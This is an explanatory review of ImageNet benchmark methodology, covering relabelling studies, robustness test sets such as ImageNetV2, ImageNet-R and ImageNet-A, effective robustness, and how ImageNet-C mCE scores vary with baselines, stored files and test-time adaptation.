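In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Lucas Beyer and colleagues published new labels for the validation set, called ReaL ("reassessed labels"). They chose six models with accurate and varied predictions, and had people annotate the images on which the models disagreed. They discarded 3,163 images because the annotators disagreed, which left 46,837. An image can have several ReaL labels, and a prediction that matches any of them counts as correct.

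Scores in OpenCodePapers' ReaL table are much closer together than the same models' top-1 scores:

| Model | Top-1 accuracy | ReaL accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model soups (BASIC-L) | 90.98% | 91.03% |
| Model soups (ViT-G/14) | 90.94% | 91.20% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels (EfficientNet-L2) | 90.2% | 91.02% |
| Meta Pseudo Labels (EfficientNet-B6-Wide) | 90.0% | 91.12% |
| TokenLearner L/8 | 88.87% | 91.05% |
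| VOLO-D5 | 87.1% | 90.6% |

VOLO-D5, which used no extra data, trails the BASIC-L soup by 3.9 points on the original labels and by 0.4 points on ReaL. The two soups swap order on ReaL, as do the two Meta Pseudo Labels models. An entry called "Baseline (ViT-G/14)" from the model soups paper ranks first on ReaL with 91.78%, ahead of both soups. The row doesn't show whether that entry is a typical single model or the best of many picked on this same test. CoCa has no ReaL score in the table.

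The gaps are narrower partly because top models have become good at guessing which of several acceptable labels the original annotators chose. Peychev and colleagues cite a study by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2020), who collected multiple labels for 10,000 validation images. Top-1 accuracy was 10% lower on images with several objects than on images with one, but the difference disappeared when a label for any object in the image counted as correct. Errors in ReaL itself may also narrow the gaps between the top scores.

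Even the ordinary top-1 table includes scores on revised labels. SimpleNetV1-small-075 has one row at 68.15% and another, with "correct-labels" added to its name, at 75.66%. The 7.5-point gain apparently comes from changing the labels.

Other audits have counted different things. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues (2021) used a program to find suspicious labels, paid workers to check them, and estimated that at least 2,900 validation labels (5.8%) are wrong. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues (2020) had expert labellers review every prediction that 72 models made on 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Vijay Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) had a panel of experts examine 676 remaining mistakes by two leading models. In 298 of them (44%), the model was right, the image was ambiguous, or the original label was wrong or problematic.

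Wrong labels don't necessarily favour one model over another. But the 2,900 wrong labels are 290 times CoCa's lead over the second-place model, so a very slight difference in how the two perform on the mislabelled images could reverse their order.

### Accuracy and serious mistakes

Given these problems, Peychev and colleagues tested whether top-1 accuracy still measures anything useful. They used 962 models that differed in architecture, size, training method and pretraining data. Reviewing so many models' errors by hand would have taken too long, so they built a program to sort the errors by severity.

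The program first removes correct answers that were counted as errors. Because some classes overlap, it accepts "tusker" (any animal with tusks) for an African elephant. It also accepts the label of any other object that expert annotators found in the picture. Missing labels for such objects accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

The next category is minor errors, in which a model confuses similar things, such as a cornet and a French horn. To find these, Peychev and colleagues sorted most of the 1,000 classes into 161 groups, each made up of classes that an untrained person might confuse. They also count an error as minor if the picture shows something that has no ImageNet class and the model picks a closely related class. For example, one photograph labeled "coral reef" shows butterflyfish, so the answer "rock beauty", another fish, counts as a minor error.

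The program then looks for two kinds of error that are worse but explainable. Either the object is a very unusual example of its class, or the model named something that often appears with the labelled object but isn't in the picture. It counts any remaining error as a severe failure. If several explanations fit, it assigns the mildest, so it may undercount severe failures.

The share of severe failures fell sharply as top-1 accuracy rose, across architectures, model sizes and pretraining datasets. Top-1 accuracy understates how good the best models are, but a model with a clearly higher score usually makes fewer severe failures. The trend covers models from roughly 50% to above 90% accuracy, so it supports a comparison between models at 80% and 88% much better than one between models at 90.98% and 91.0%.

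Among models with equal top-1 or multi-label accuracy, those pretrained on more data made fewer severe errors.

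## New test sets from 2019: does a higher ImageNet score predict robustness?

The simplest way to choose a robust classifier would be to take the one with the highest ImageNet accuracy, and there is good evidence for doing so. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared 219 models' accuracy on the ImageNet validation images with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs. On a nonlinear scale, validation accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in ImageNetV2 accuracy. If this were true of every distribution shift, separate robustness tables would be unnecessary, because the accuracy table would put the models in nearly the same order and lists more of them.

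A higher ImageNet score predicts robustness well for photographs like ImageNet's own and for models whose accuracies are far apart. It often fails to do so when the images are of other kinds or the models have similar accuracies.

### Repeating the test with new photographs

Recht and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether years of tuning on the same validation images had produced models that do well only on those images. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could, searching the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's and paying Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check them. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given class. The grids included some original validation images, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected old and new pictures. They then drew ten new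 images per class with selection rates similar to those of the originals, and removed any with wrong labels.

Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 points on the 10,000 new images. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the models' ranking hardly changed, with AlexNet still in 64th place. The models that changed places at the top were less than half a point apart.

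Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could account for only about one point either way with 10,000 images. Overfitting to the validation set was the explanation most people would have expected. In that case newer models should lose more, because their developers had built on more rounds of tuning with the same images. The results showed the opposite:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

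Each point gained on the old images came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones, so newer models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images. This is strong evidence that the progress on ImageNet was real. It doesn't rule out every form of overfitting, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, because overfitting that lowered every model's new score by the same amount would leave the slope of 1.11 unchanged.

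The remaining explanation is that the new images are harder in some way. To test how much the selection of images matters, Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates:

| Images chosen for each class | Average share of workers who selected them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that match the original selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Ten that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
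| The ten that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels and come from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between them. Logan Engstrom and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in how Recht and colleagues matched the selection rates, and estimated that correcting it would shrink the drop to about 3.6 points. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about the models, and the stable ranking is the more reliable result.

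### Drawings, odd angles and hard cases

ImageNetV2 is a mild test, because its builders tried to change nothing. Four other test sets from 2019 and 2020 change something on purpose.

ImageNet-Sketch, by Haohan Wang and colleagues (2019), has 50,889 drawings without colour or texture, about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. A model that recognises a leopard mainly by its spots should do badly on it.

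ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 of the ImageNet classes. Workers on the original ImageNet were instructed to reject paintings and drawings. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected such images by searching mainly Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results, and graduate students checked them again. The set also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so a model's results on the two sets are not independent.

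ObjectNet (2019) tests models on unusual views of objects. Crowd workers took new photographs for it, with controls on the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, according to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021). ObjectNet has 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 classes. The "A" stands for "adversarial", though the photographs are unaltered. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They also limited each type of confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, to 15 examples, and then picked clear images by hand. Of the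 81,413 dragonfly photographs they started with, 8,925 remained after the classifier test, 1,452 remained after the limit on confusions, and 80 are in the final set. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% of ImageNet-A right.

### A test built from one model's mistakes

This filter makes ResNet-50 a misleading baseline on ImageNet-A. ResNet-50 scores close to zero because the builders removed the photographs it classified correctly. Another network that is no better in general but makes different mistakes will get some of the remaining photographs right and look like an improvement.

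*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) shows this effect across many models, with a sharp bend at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models below that accuracy scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, the score expected from guessing among 200 classes. Above it, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A 20-point gain on ImageNet-A can therefore correspond to quite a small improvement on ordinary images. DINOv2's 75.9% on ImageNet-A is a real achievement, but its lead over ResNet-50 overstates the progress.

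### Choosing from 200 classes or 1,000

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the tester must decide whether the model can choose from all 1,000 or only those 200. Suppose a model is shown an embroidered goldfish, and its highest output is for a class outside the 200, but "goldfish" has the highest output among the 200. Its answer is wrong if all 1,000 classes are allowed and right if only the 200 are. Restricting the classes never makes a right answer wrong, so it can raise a score but not lower it.

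It also changes the clean accuracy to use for comparison. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a ResNet-50 misclassifies 63.9% of ImageNet-R and 7.9% of the ordinary validation images from the same 200 classes. On all 1,000 classes, its error is about 24%. A paper that used the 24% figure as its baseline would report an accuracy drop of about 40 points instead of 56.

Taori and colleagues restricted predictions to the shared classes and used matching subsets of the validation images. Two ImageNet-R scores in the same results table may have been computed under different rules.

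### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues ran 204 models themselves in 213 test conditions, so the evaluation protocol was the same for every model. They also wanted to separate robustness from accuracy, because a model that is more accurate in general will also be more accurate on shifted images.

They first fitted a curve to 78 standard models, which had trained only on ImageNet-1k and had no special robustness method. The curve *β* gives the accuracy to expect on the shifted set from a model with a given clean accuracy. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and the expected score:

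*ρ* = accuracy on the shifted set − *β*(clean accuracy)

The fitted curve is a straight line on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy *p* with ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Stretching the differences near 100% makes sense because going from 98% to 99% removes half of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only a fiftieth.

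The weakest system in the ImageNetV2 experiment shows why the choice of scale matters. It used Fisher vectors, a method from before deep learning, and scored 35.1% on the old images and 24.1% on the new ones. The straight-line formula for raw percentages predicts 18.8% on the new images. A straight line on the logit scale, drawn through only AlexNet and the best network, predicts 26.2%, which is much closer. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which has a similar shape to the logit scale.

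As an example of effective robustness, take the Noisy Student version of EfficientNet-L2, which had a clean accuracy of 88.3% in these tests:

1. The curve predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%.
2. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%.
3. Its effective robustness is therefore 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points.

The model was one of the most robust in the study by this measure, even though it used 300 million extra images. Most methods designed to improve robustness had no effect on ImageNetV2 accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicted. Scores on synthetic corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C, correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (*r* = 0.24), and resistance to adversarial attacks did not correlate with it (*r* = −0.05).

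The curve fits ImageNetV2 almost perfectly over the full range of models, but it can put models with similar ImageNet scores in the wrong order. A BiT model pretrained on ImageNet-21k scored 84.8% on ImageNet and fell 1.35 points below the curve. A ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram pictures scored 84.2% and was 1.5 points above it. By these figures, the BiT model was about 2 points behind on ImageNetV2, although it was 0.6 points ahead on ImageNet. Even the standard models were up to about a point off the curve. Some of this scatter is chance, since the standard error on 10,000 images is almost half a point.

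### A method that beats the curve

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed an early version of Taori and colleagues' conclusions, arguing that distorting the training images can improve robustness to natural shifts. They cited ImageNet-R as a clear example. Their method, DeepAugment, passes each training image through an image-processing network with randomly altered weights. They combined it with AugMix, which mixes simpler distortions.

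| ResNet-50 version | Error on ordinary images, 200 classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| Adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |

DeepAugment and AugMix cut the error on ImageNet-R by 10.7 points but barely changed the error on clean images, so clean accuracy alone would not have predicted the improvement.

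Taori and colleagues added these models to their tests and confirmed the result. The ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but −0.1 on ImageNetV2. The two groups' findings are compatible because the method helps when texture and style change, but not with new photographs of the usual kind. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that no augmentation method much improved a shopfront classifier when the test pictures came from a different country. A model's robustness therefore depends on the kind of distribution shift, and one test can't measure it for all kinds.

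The last row of the table shows a problem with judging models by how much accuracy they lose. Adversarial training gave the smallest gap between the two errors, 43.5 points, but also the highest error on ImageNet-R. The gap is small because the model also does badly on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, which is how much a method changes a model's accuracy on the shifted set. A useful method should improve both measures.

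### How far the line extends

Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 trained models and found the same pattern well beyond ImageNet, in small-image benchmarks, satellite images and wildlife camera photographs. Changing the architecture, the length of training or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the line rather than off it. For ImageNet, though, their list of precise trends includes only one shifted test set, ImageNetV2. The 99.6% figure applies to that set, whose builders had tried to keep the shift as small as possible.

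Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Each image has a difficulty *τ*, each classifier has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², a classifier's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

On the probit scale, which undoes Φ, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for every test set, so scores on any two test sets must lie on a line. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation, but it shows that the pattern requires all the differences between classifiers to come down to one number. If some classifiers are better with textures and others with shapes, a test set of drawings can change their ranking.

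Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much information robustness scores add to ImageNet accuracy. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of 12 families each of 39 models belonged to, based on the model's scores. Adding robustness scores to ImageNet accuracy improved the guesses only a little, and the models ranked similarly on all the robustness measures. This supports using ImageNet accuracy to judge robustness. But telling families apart is a different task from finding the more robust of two models, and Djolonga and colleagues note that another collection of models might give a different result.

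However, they also found that larger models and more pretraining data improved scores on the shifted sets much more than they improved ImageNet accuracy, so two models can score almost the same on ImageNet and differ substantially on other test sets. CLIP is the best-known model that departs from the linear trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted sets.

### Close competitors change places

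Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested the kind of comparison that new papers usually make. Many self-supervised methods had each claimed to beat the last by about one point on ImageNet. Ozbulak and colleagues took twelve of these methods, all with the same ResNet-50 architecture, and trained a linear classifier on each one's frozen features. Five of the twelve are enough to show the pattern:

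| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1% | 61.4% | 18.9% | 19.2% |
| SwAV | 75.0% | 61.3% | 18.7% | 19.3% |
| MoCo | 74.4% | 61.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 59.6% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| BYOL | 73.1% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 21.4% |

The top three methods on ImageNet keep their places on ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, MoCo moves from third to first, while DINO and SwAV fall to seventh and eighth. DINO leads MoCo by 0.7 points on ImageNet but trails it by 5.5 points on ImageNet-R and 6.9 on ImageNet-Sketch. Across all twelve methods, the rank correlation with ImageNet is 0.92 for ImageNetV2 but only 0.60 for ImageNet-R.

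Architecture can't explain these reversals, and chance is very unlikely to, because the gaps are several points on 30,000 images. But Ozbulak and colleagues tested one published network per method, so the results may partly reflect particular training runs or settings.

Their ImageNet-A results are less informative. All twelve networks are ResNet-50s and score between 1.1% and 3.3%, as expected on a test that was filtered using ResNet-50s. One method, OBoW, rises from seventh to first on this test with 3.3%.

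Even the ImageNet-R column is hard to compare with other papers. The best method gets 24.4% right, while Hendrycks and colleagues' standard ResNet-50 got 36.1%. The supervised ResNet-50 may be better at renditions, or one group may have restricted the answers to 200 classes while the other allowed all 1,000.

### When higher accuracy goes with lower robustness

In all these cases, a higher ImageNet score was at worst a poor predictor of robustness. But gains on familiar data can also cause losses on shifted data. Suppose the training photographs nearly always show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the new test set shows the reverse. A model that relies more on the background will do better on the familiar images and worse on the new ones.

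Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such trade-offs in practice. Their main case was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test whether a classifier can detect breast cancer in samples from a hospital outside its training data. Miller and colleagues had already reported it as an exception to the line. Among their models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, the same as random guessing, to 95%.

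Teney and colleagues took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained the last layer of each many times, for one to ten epochs. They also used a method that trains copies of a classifier to rely on different features, which gave them a much wider range of models. Among classifiers built on the same network, accuracy on the new hospital rose with accuracy on the familiar hospitals up to a certain point, then fell as accuracy on the familiar hospitals kept rising. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They argue that earlier studies missed these trade-offs because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

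The same criticism could apply to ImageNet. Developers choose which models to publish largely by validation accuracy, so a model that gave up some accuracy for robustness is less likely to appear in a result table or a study of published models. Taori and colleagues' collection is less open to this objection because it includes dozens of models that researchers had built for robustness. Camelyon17 also differs from ImageNet in that it has only two classes and its images depend strongly on each hospital's staining and imaging methods. Teney and colleagues' results show that the linear trend doesn't hold on every dataset, but they don't show that it reverses on ImageNet.

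In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) find that noisy training data, combined with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers.

### Datasets from practical applications

All the ImageNet variants use ImageNet's classes, and most of their images come from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt used six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as diagnosing eye disease, identifying diseased cassava leaves and monitoring wildlife. They fine-tuned 19 architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on each dataset.

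Among architectures that scored above 70% on ImageNet, a higher ImageNet score made little difference on four of the six datasets, where each extra point went with a gain of 0.05 points or less. The gain was larger for wildlife photographs (0.11 points) and microscope images of proteins (0.29 points). Scores on the satellite dataset were already around 99%, so there was little room to improve.

That explanation doesn't work for the eye-disease dataset, where there was room for improvement but a better ImageNet architecture didn't help. The winner of a public competition scored 0.936 on the dataset's agreement measure, where 1 is perfect. With larger images, more augmentation and extra data, Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 and a newer architecture both reached 0.896, and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890.

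As Fang and colleagues point out, these experiments measure transfer rather than robustness, because each model was trained on the new task before it was tested. They still matter to anyone who uses an ImageNet ranking to choose a model for practical work, since such models are often fine-tuned.

### Which conclusions a ranking supports

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, provide a way to sort out this evidence. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists use to decide what a test score entitles them to conclude. An intelligence test records answers to puzzles, and any claim about a person's general ability needs further assumptions. The same applies to benchmarks:

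scores and assumptions → conclusion

They ask researchers to state the conclusion they want, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For ImageNet, they distinguish three steps that go progressively further beyond the score:

- **Generalisation** is the step to new images of the same kind. It requires a large enough random sample of test images that had no influence on the models. Years of tuning on the validation set break the last condition, but the stable ranking on ImageNetV2 suggests that this did little harm to comparisons.
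- **Extrapolation** is the step to other datasets and measures. It requires results to stay similar when the images, the task or the metric changes.
- **Conceptualisation** is the step to image classification as a whole. It requires the classes, images and metric to represent the task well, which is doubtful when many pictures show several objects and have only one label.

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is much better for ranking models than for estimating their absolute accuracy. A model with 80% accuracy on ImageNet may be far less accurate on other images, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on other image benchmarks. In one study they cite, six architectures trained from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet, showed relative gains similar to those on ImageNet. They consider this evidence enough to justify using ImageNet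 to track engineering progress.

How well ImageNet accuracy predicts which of two models is more robust depends on the models and the distribution shift. If two standard models trained only on ImageNet-1k are ten points apart, the better one will almost certainly also be better on new photographs like those in ImageNetV2. If they are less than a point apart, or were trained on different data, their ImageNet ranking is weak evidence even for such photographs. On drawings and other renditions, the model with the higher ImageNet accuracy can be several points worse, as happened with DINO and MoCo.

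In Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, deciding which model to use has further requirements. The score must reflect what is useful for the purpose, and the decision must be fair to different groups of people and have no harmful wider effects. An ImageNet ranking provides no evidence about fairness or wider effects.

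## Scores on corrupted images: one benchmark, several test procedures

One archived ImageNet-C table lists a standard ResNet-50 five times, with scores from 76.7 down to 50.5. All five rows use the same test images and metric, but they differ in whether and how the network could adapt to the corrupted images during the test. ImageNet-C scores also depend on whether the training images resembled the corrupted ones, and on choices that the tables don't record, such as how the tester stores and crops the images.

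### Fifteen kinds of damage

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by damaging the 50,000 validation images in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

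There are 15 corruptions with five severities each, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, for a total of 3.75 million test images. Some corruptions, such as fog, also vary from image to image.

The benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions it was not trained on, so networks should not train on the benchmark's 15 corruptions. Researchers who do train on them should say so. Other distortions, such as uniform noise, are allowed even if they resemble the 15, and so are ordinary cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

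### From error rates to mCE

The corruption error (CE) for one type of corruption compares a model's errors with AlexNet's:

CE = (*E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ + *E*₅) / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + *A*₅)

Here *E*₁ to *E*₅ are the model's top-1 error rates at the five severities, and *A*₁ to *A*₅ are AlexNet's. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Suppose the results for fog were as follows (the numbers are invented):

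| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's error | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |
| Model's error | 25% | 35% | 45% | 60% | 80% | 245 |

The model's corruption error for fog is 245 / 350 = 70%. For a real ResNet-50, Hendrycks and Dietterich report 15 corruption errors, ranging from 57 (brightness) to 89 (glass blur). These rounded values average 76.9, close to the published mCE of 76.7.

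Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the score, but it also gives easy corruptions more weight. If AlexNet's average error on a corruption is 50%, reducing a model's error by five percentage points lowers its CE by 10 points. If AlexNet's error is 90%, the same reduction lowers CE by only 5.6 points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which measures how far a model falls from its own clean performance. With *E*₀ and *A*₀ as the clean error rates, it is

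relative CE = (*E*₁ + … + *E*₅ − 5*E*₀) / (*A*₁ + … + *A*₅ − 5*A*₀)

If the clean errors in the fog example are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the relative CE is (245 − 120) / (350 − 220) = 96%. The model makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet in fog, but fog raises its error rate by almost as much as it raises AlexNet's.

### Scores that reverse a ranking

Two invented models show how much depends on the choice of score:

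| | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76% | 85% | B |
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 40% | 48% | B |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 52.6% | 56.5% | B |
| Points lost | 36 | 37 | A |

Model B classifies more corrupted images correctly than model A and keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but its accuracy drops by one point more. A would therefore rank as more robust in a paper that reports points lost.

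The same reversal happens with real networks. AlexNet scores 100 by definition on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNet-50 does much better on mCE, at 76.7, but slightly worse on relative mCE, at 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from such results that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks, and that the better mCE came mostly from better general accuracy.

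For someone who has to classify corrupted images, accuracy on those images is more useful than the relative score, which is based on how much accuracy drops from clean to corrupted images. A model that guesses at random shows no drop, even though its accuracy is poor on both. The relative score is better suited to testing whether a method specifically addresses corruption.

An average over 15 corruptions can also hide drops in accuracy on some of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 network on images with added Gaussian noise. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% on images with altered contrast.

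### Different scores called mCE

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do in place of AlexNet, and some later papers took another one:

- *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) divides by ResNet-50's errors and uses only 5,000 of the validation images. It gives a small ConvNeXt a corruption error of 68.2 for brightness. ResNet-50's own brightness score is 57 on the AlexNet scale, so 68.2 corresponds to roughly 39 there.
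- *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) has no baseline model and uses only severities 2 and 5. It warns that its mCE values are not directly comparable with published ones.
- *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of a network called VGG16-BN. The small network MnasNet has an mCE of 1.85 there, or 185%, despite a clean accuracy above 97%.

Anyone who copied these numbers into a table headed "mCE" would be mixing four scales.

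### Stored files or fresh corruptions

Testers can download ImageNet-C as image files or generate it by running the corruption code on the original validation images. The downloadable files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has compression damage. People can hardly see the difference, but it can greatly change a network's accuracy. When Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained network on Gaussian noise of severity 5, it classified 57% of the images correctly with noise generated in memory and 10% with the stored files.

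Averaged over all five severities, the results for Gaussian noise were:

| Inception v3 | Generated in memory | Stored JPEGs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Training on noisy images | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise improves the score by 27.2 points when the corruptions are generated in memory, but by only 3.7 when they are loaded from the stored, compressed files. The network had apparently learned to handle uncompressed noise specifically, and compression changed the noise enough to undo most of the benefit. The same method could therefore look like a large advance in one paper and a small one in another, depending on which version of the test each used.

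Hendrycks and Dietterich say on their code page that they strongly prefer testers to use the stored files, because everyone then tests on identical images. Not everyone has done so, and the result tables have no field showing who used the stored files.

### Image size, cropping and severity

The stored images are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, so a tester who mistakenly applied the usual resizing to 256 pixels and central crop would trim the edges a second time and lose about 23% of the picture.

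Scores are also hard to compare for networks that take larger images. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), the paper that introduced ConvNeXt, tests its networks on the whole picture at 384 pixels but crops at 224. For ImageNet-C, a tester can either enlarge the stored 224-pixel files or run the corruption code on bigger originals. These two methods give different tests, because a blur ten pixels wide covers a smaller part of a 384-pixel image than of a 224-pixel one and so hides less. Readers can't tell from a "384" in a model's name which method the tester used.

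Some testers save time by using only severity 5, the highest. In the fog example, this gives a corruption error of 80 / 90 = 89% instead of 70%. The effect was larger for Ford and colleagues' noise-trained network, whose accuracy on the stored Gaussian noise files averaged 40.3% over the five severities but was 10% at severity 5.

### Adapting to the test images

In the usual test, a network stays fixed and classifies each corrupted image separately. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, first let networks adjust to a batch of unlabeled corrupted images. This lowered the same ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 without changing any of its learned weights.

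The method relies on batch normalisation, which many convolutional networks apply between layers. Each layer produces feature maps, which record how strongly a pattern such as an edge appears at each place in the image. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of each map's values and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the next layer's inputs in a consistent range. After training, the network normally uses the means and variances computed during training from clean images.

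Corruption makes these stored values wrong. Fog, for instance, washes out edges, so the values in an edge map become smaller and less varied. Subtracting the old mean and dividing by the old standard deviation no longer centres them, and the later layers receive numbers they never learned to handle. Schneider and colleagues recompute the statistics from the corrupted images. If few images are available, they mix old and new:

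mean = *N*/(*N* + *n*) × training mean + *n*/(*N* + *n*) × test mean

The variance follows the same formula. *n* is the number of corrupted images, and *N* sets the weight of the training images. With *N* = 16 and a single test image, that image's statistics have a weight of 1/17, or about 6%. Even so, adapting to one image can lower ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4. Eight images lower it to 65.0, and the score levels off after 16 to 32.

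Adaptation helped all the families of architecture that Schneider and colleagues tried, often by about 10 points, but it helped some training methods more than others:

| ResNet-50 training method | No adaptation | 8 images | Thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

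ANT trains a network on noise that a second network has learned to make difficult. ANT beats AugMix by 1.9 points without adaptation but loses to it by 2.6 points with full adaptation, so the choice of protocol changes the ranking as well as the scores.

Whether adaptation is fair depends on how the network will be used. A car in a sandstorm or a hospital scanner with a fixed defect produces many images with the same damage, and Schneider and colleagues argue that the usual test underestimates what networks can do in such cases. A service that receives unrelated pictures from strangers doesn't have this advantage. Adaptation works on ImageNet-C partly because the benchmark's images are sorted by type of damage. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

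The gain also disappeared for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures. One network's error barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger network's rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Vision transformers such as DINOv2 normally have no batch normalisation, so they can't be adapted this way. Schneider and colleagues recommend reporting scores with and without adaptation.

### Training on pictures that resemble the test

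Researchers can follow the rule against training on the 15 corruptions and still train a network on something very similar. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on small images, overlaying several shifted copies of each picture. These networks did much better on motion blur than networks trained on clean images. No training picture had motion blur, but the overlaid copies look like a blur. Changes of colour gave no such benefit.

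To measure how similar a training method's augmentations are to a corruption, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. They recorded how each transformation changes the features in that layer, averaged over many images. They then drew 100,000 augmentations from the training method and measured the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest one. They chose the closest rather than the average because a few similar examples are enough for a network to learn to handle a corruption. In one experiment, networks trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise continued to handle impulse noise well until its share was almost zero.

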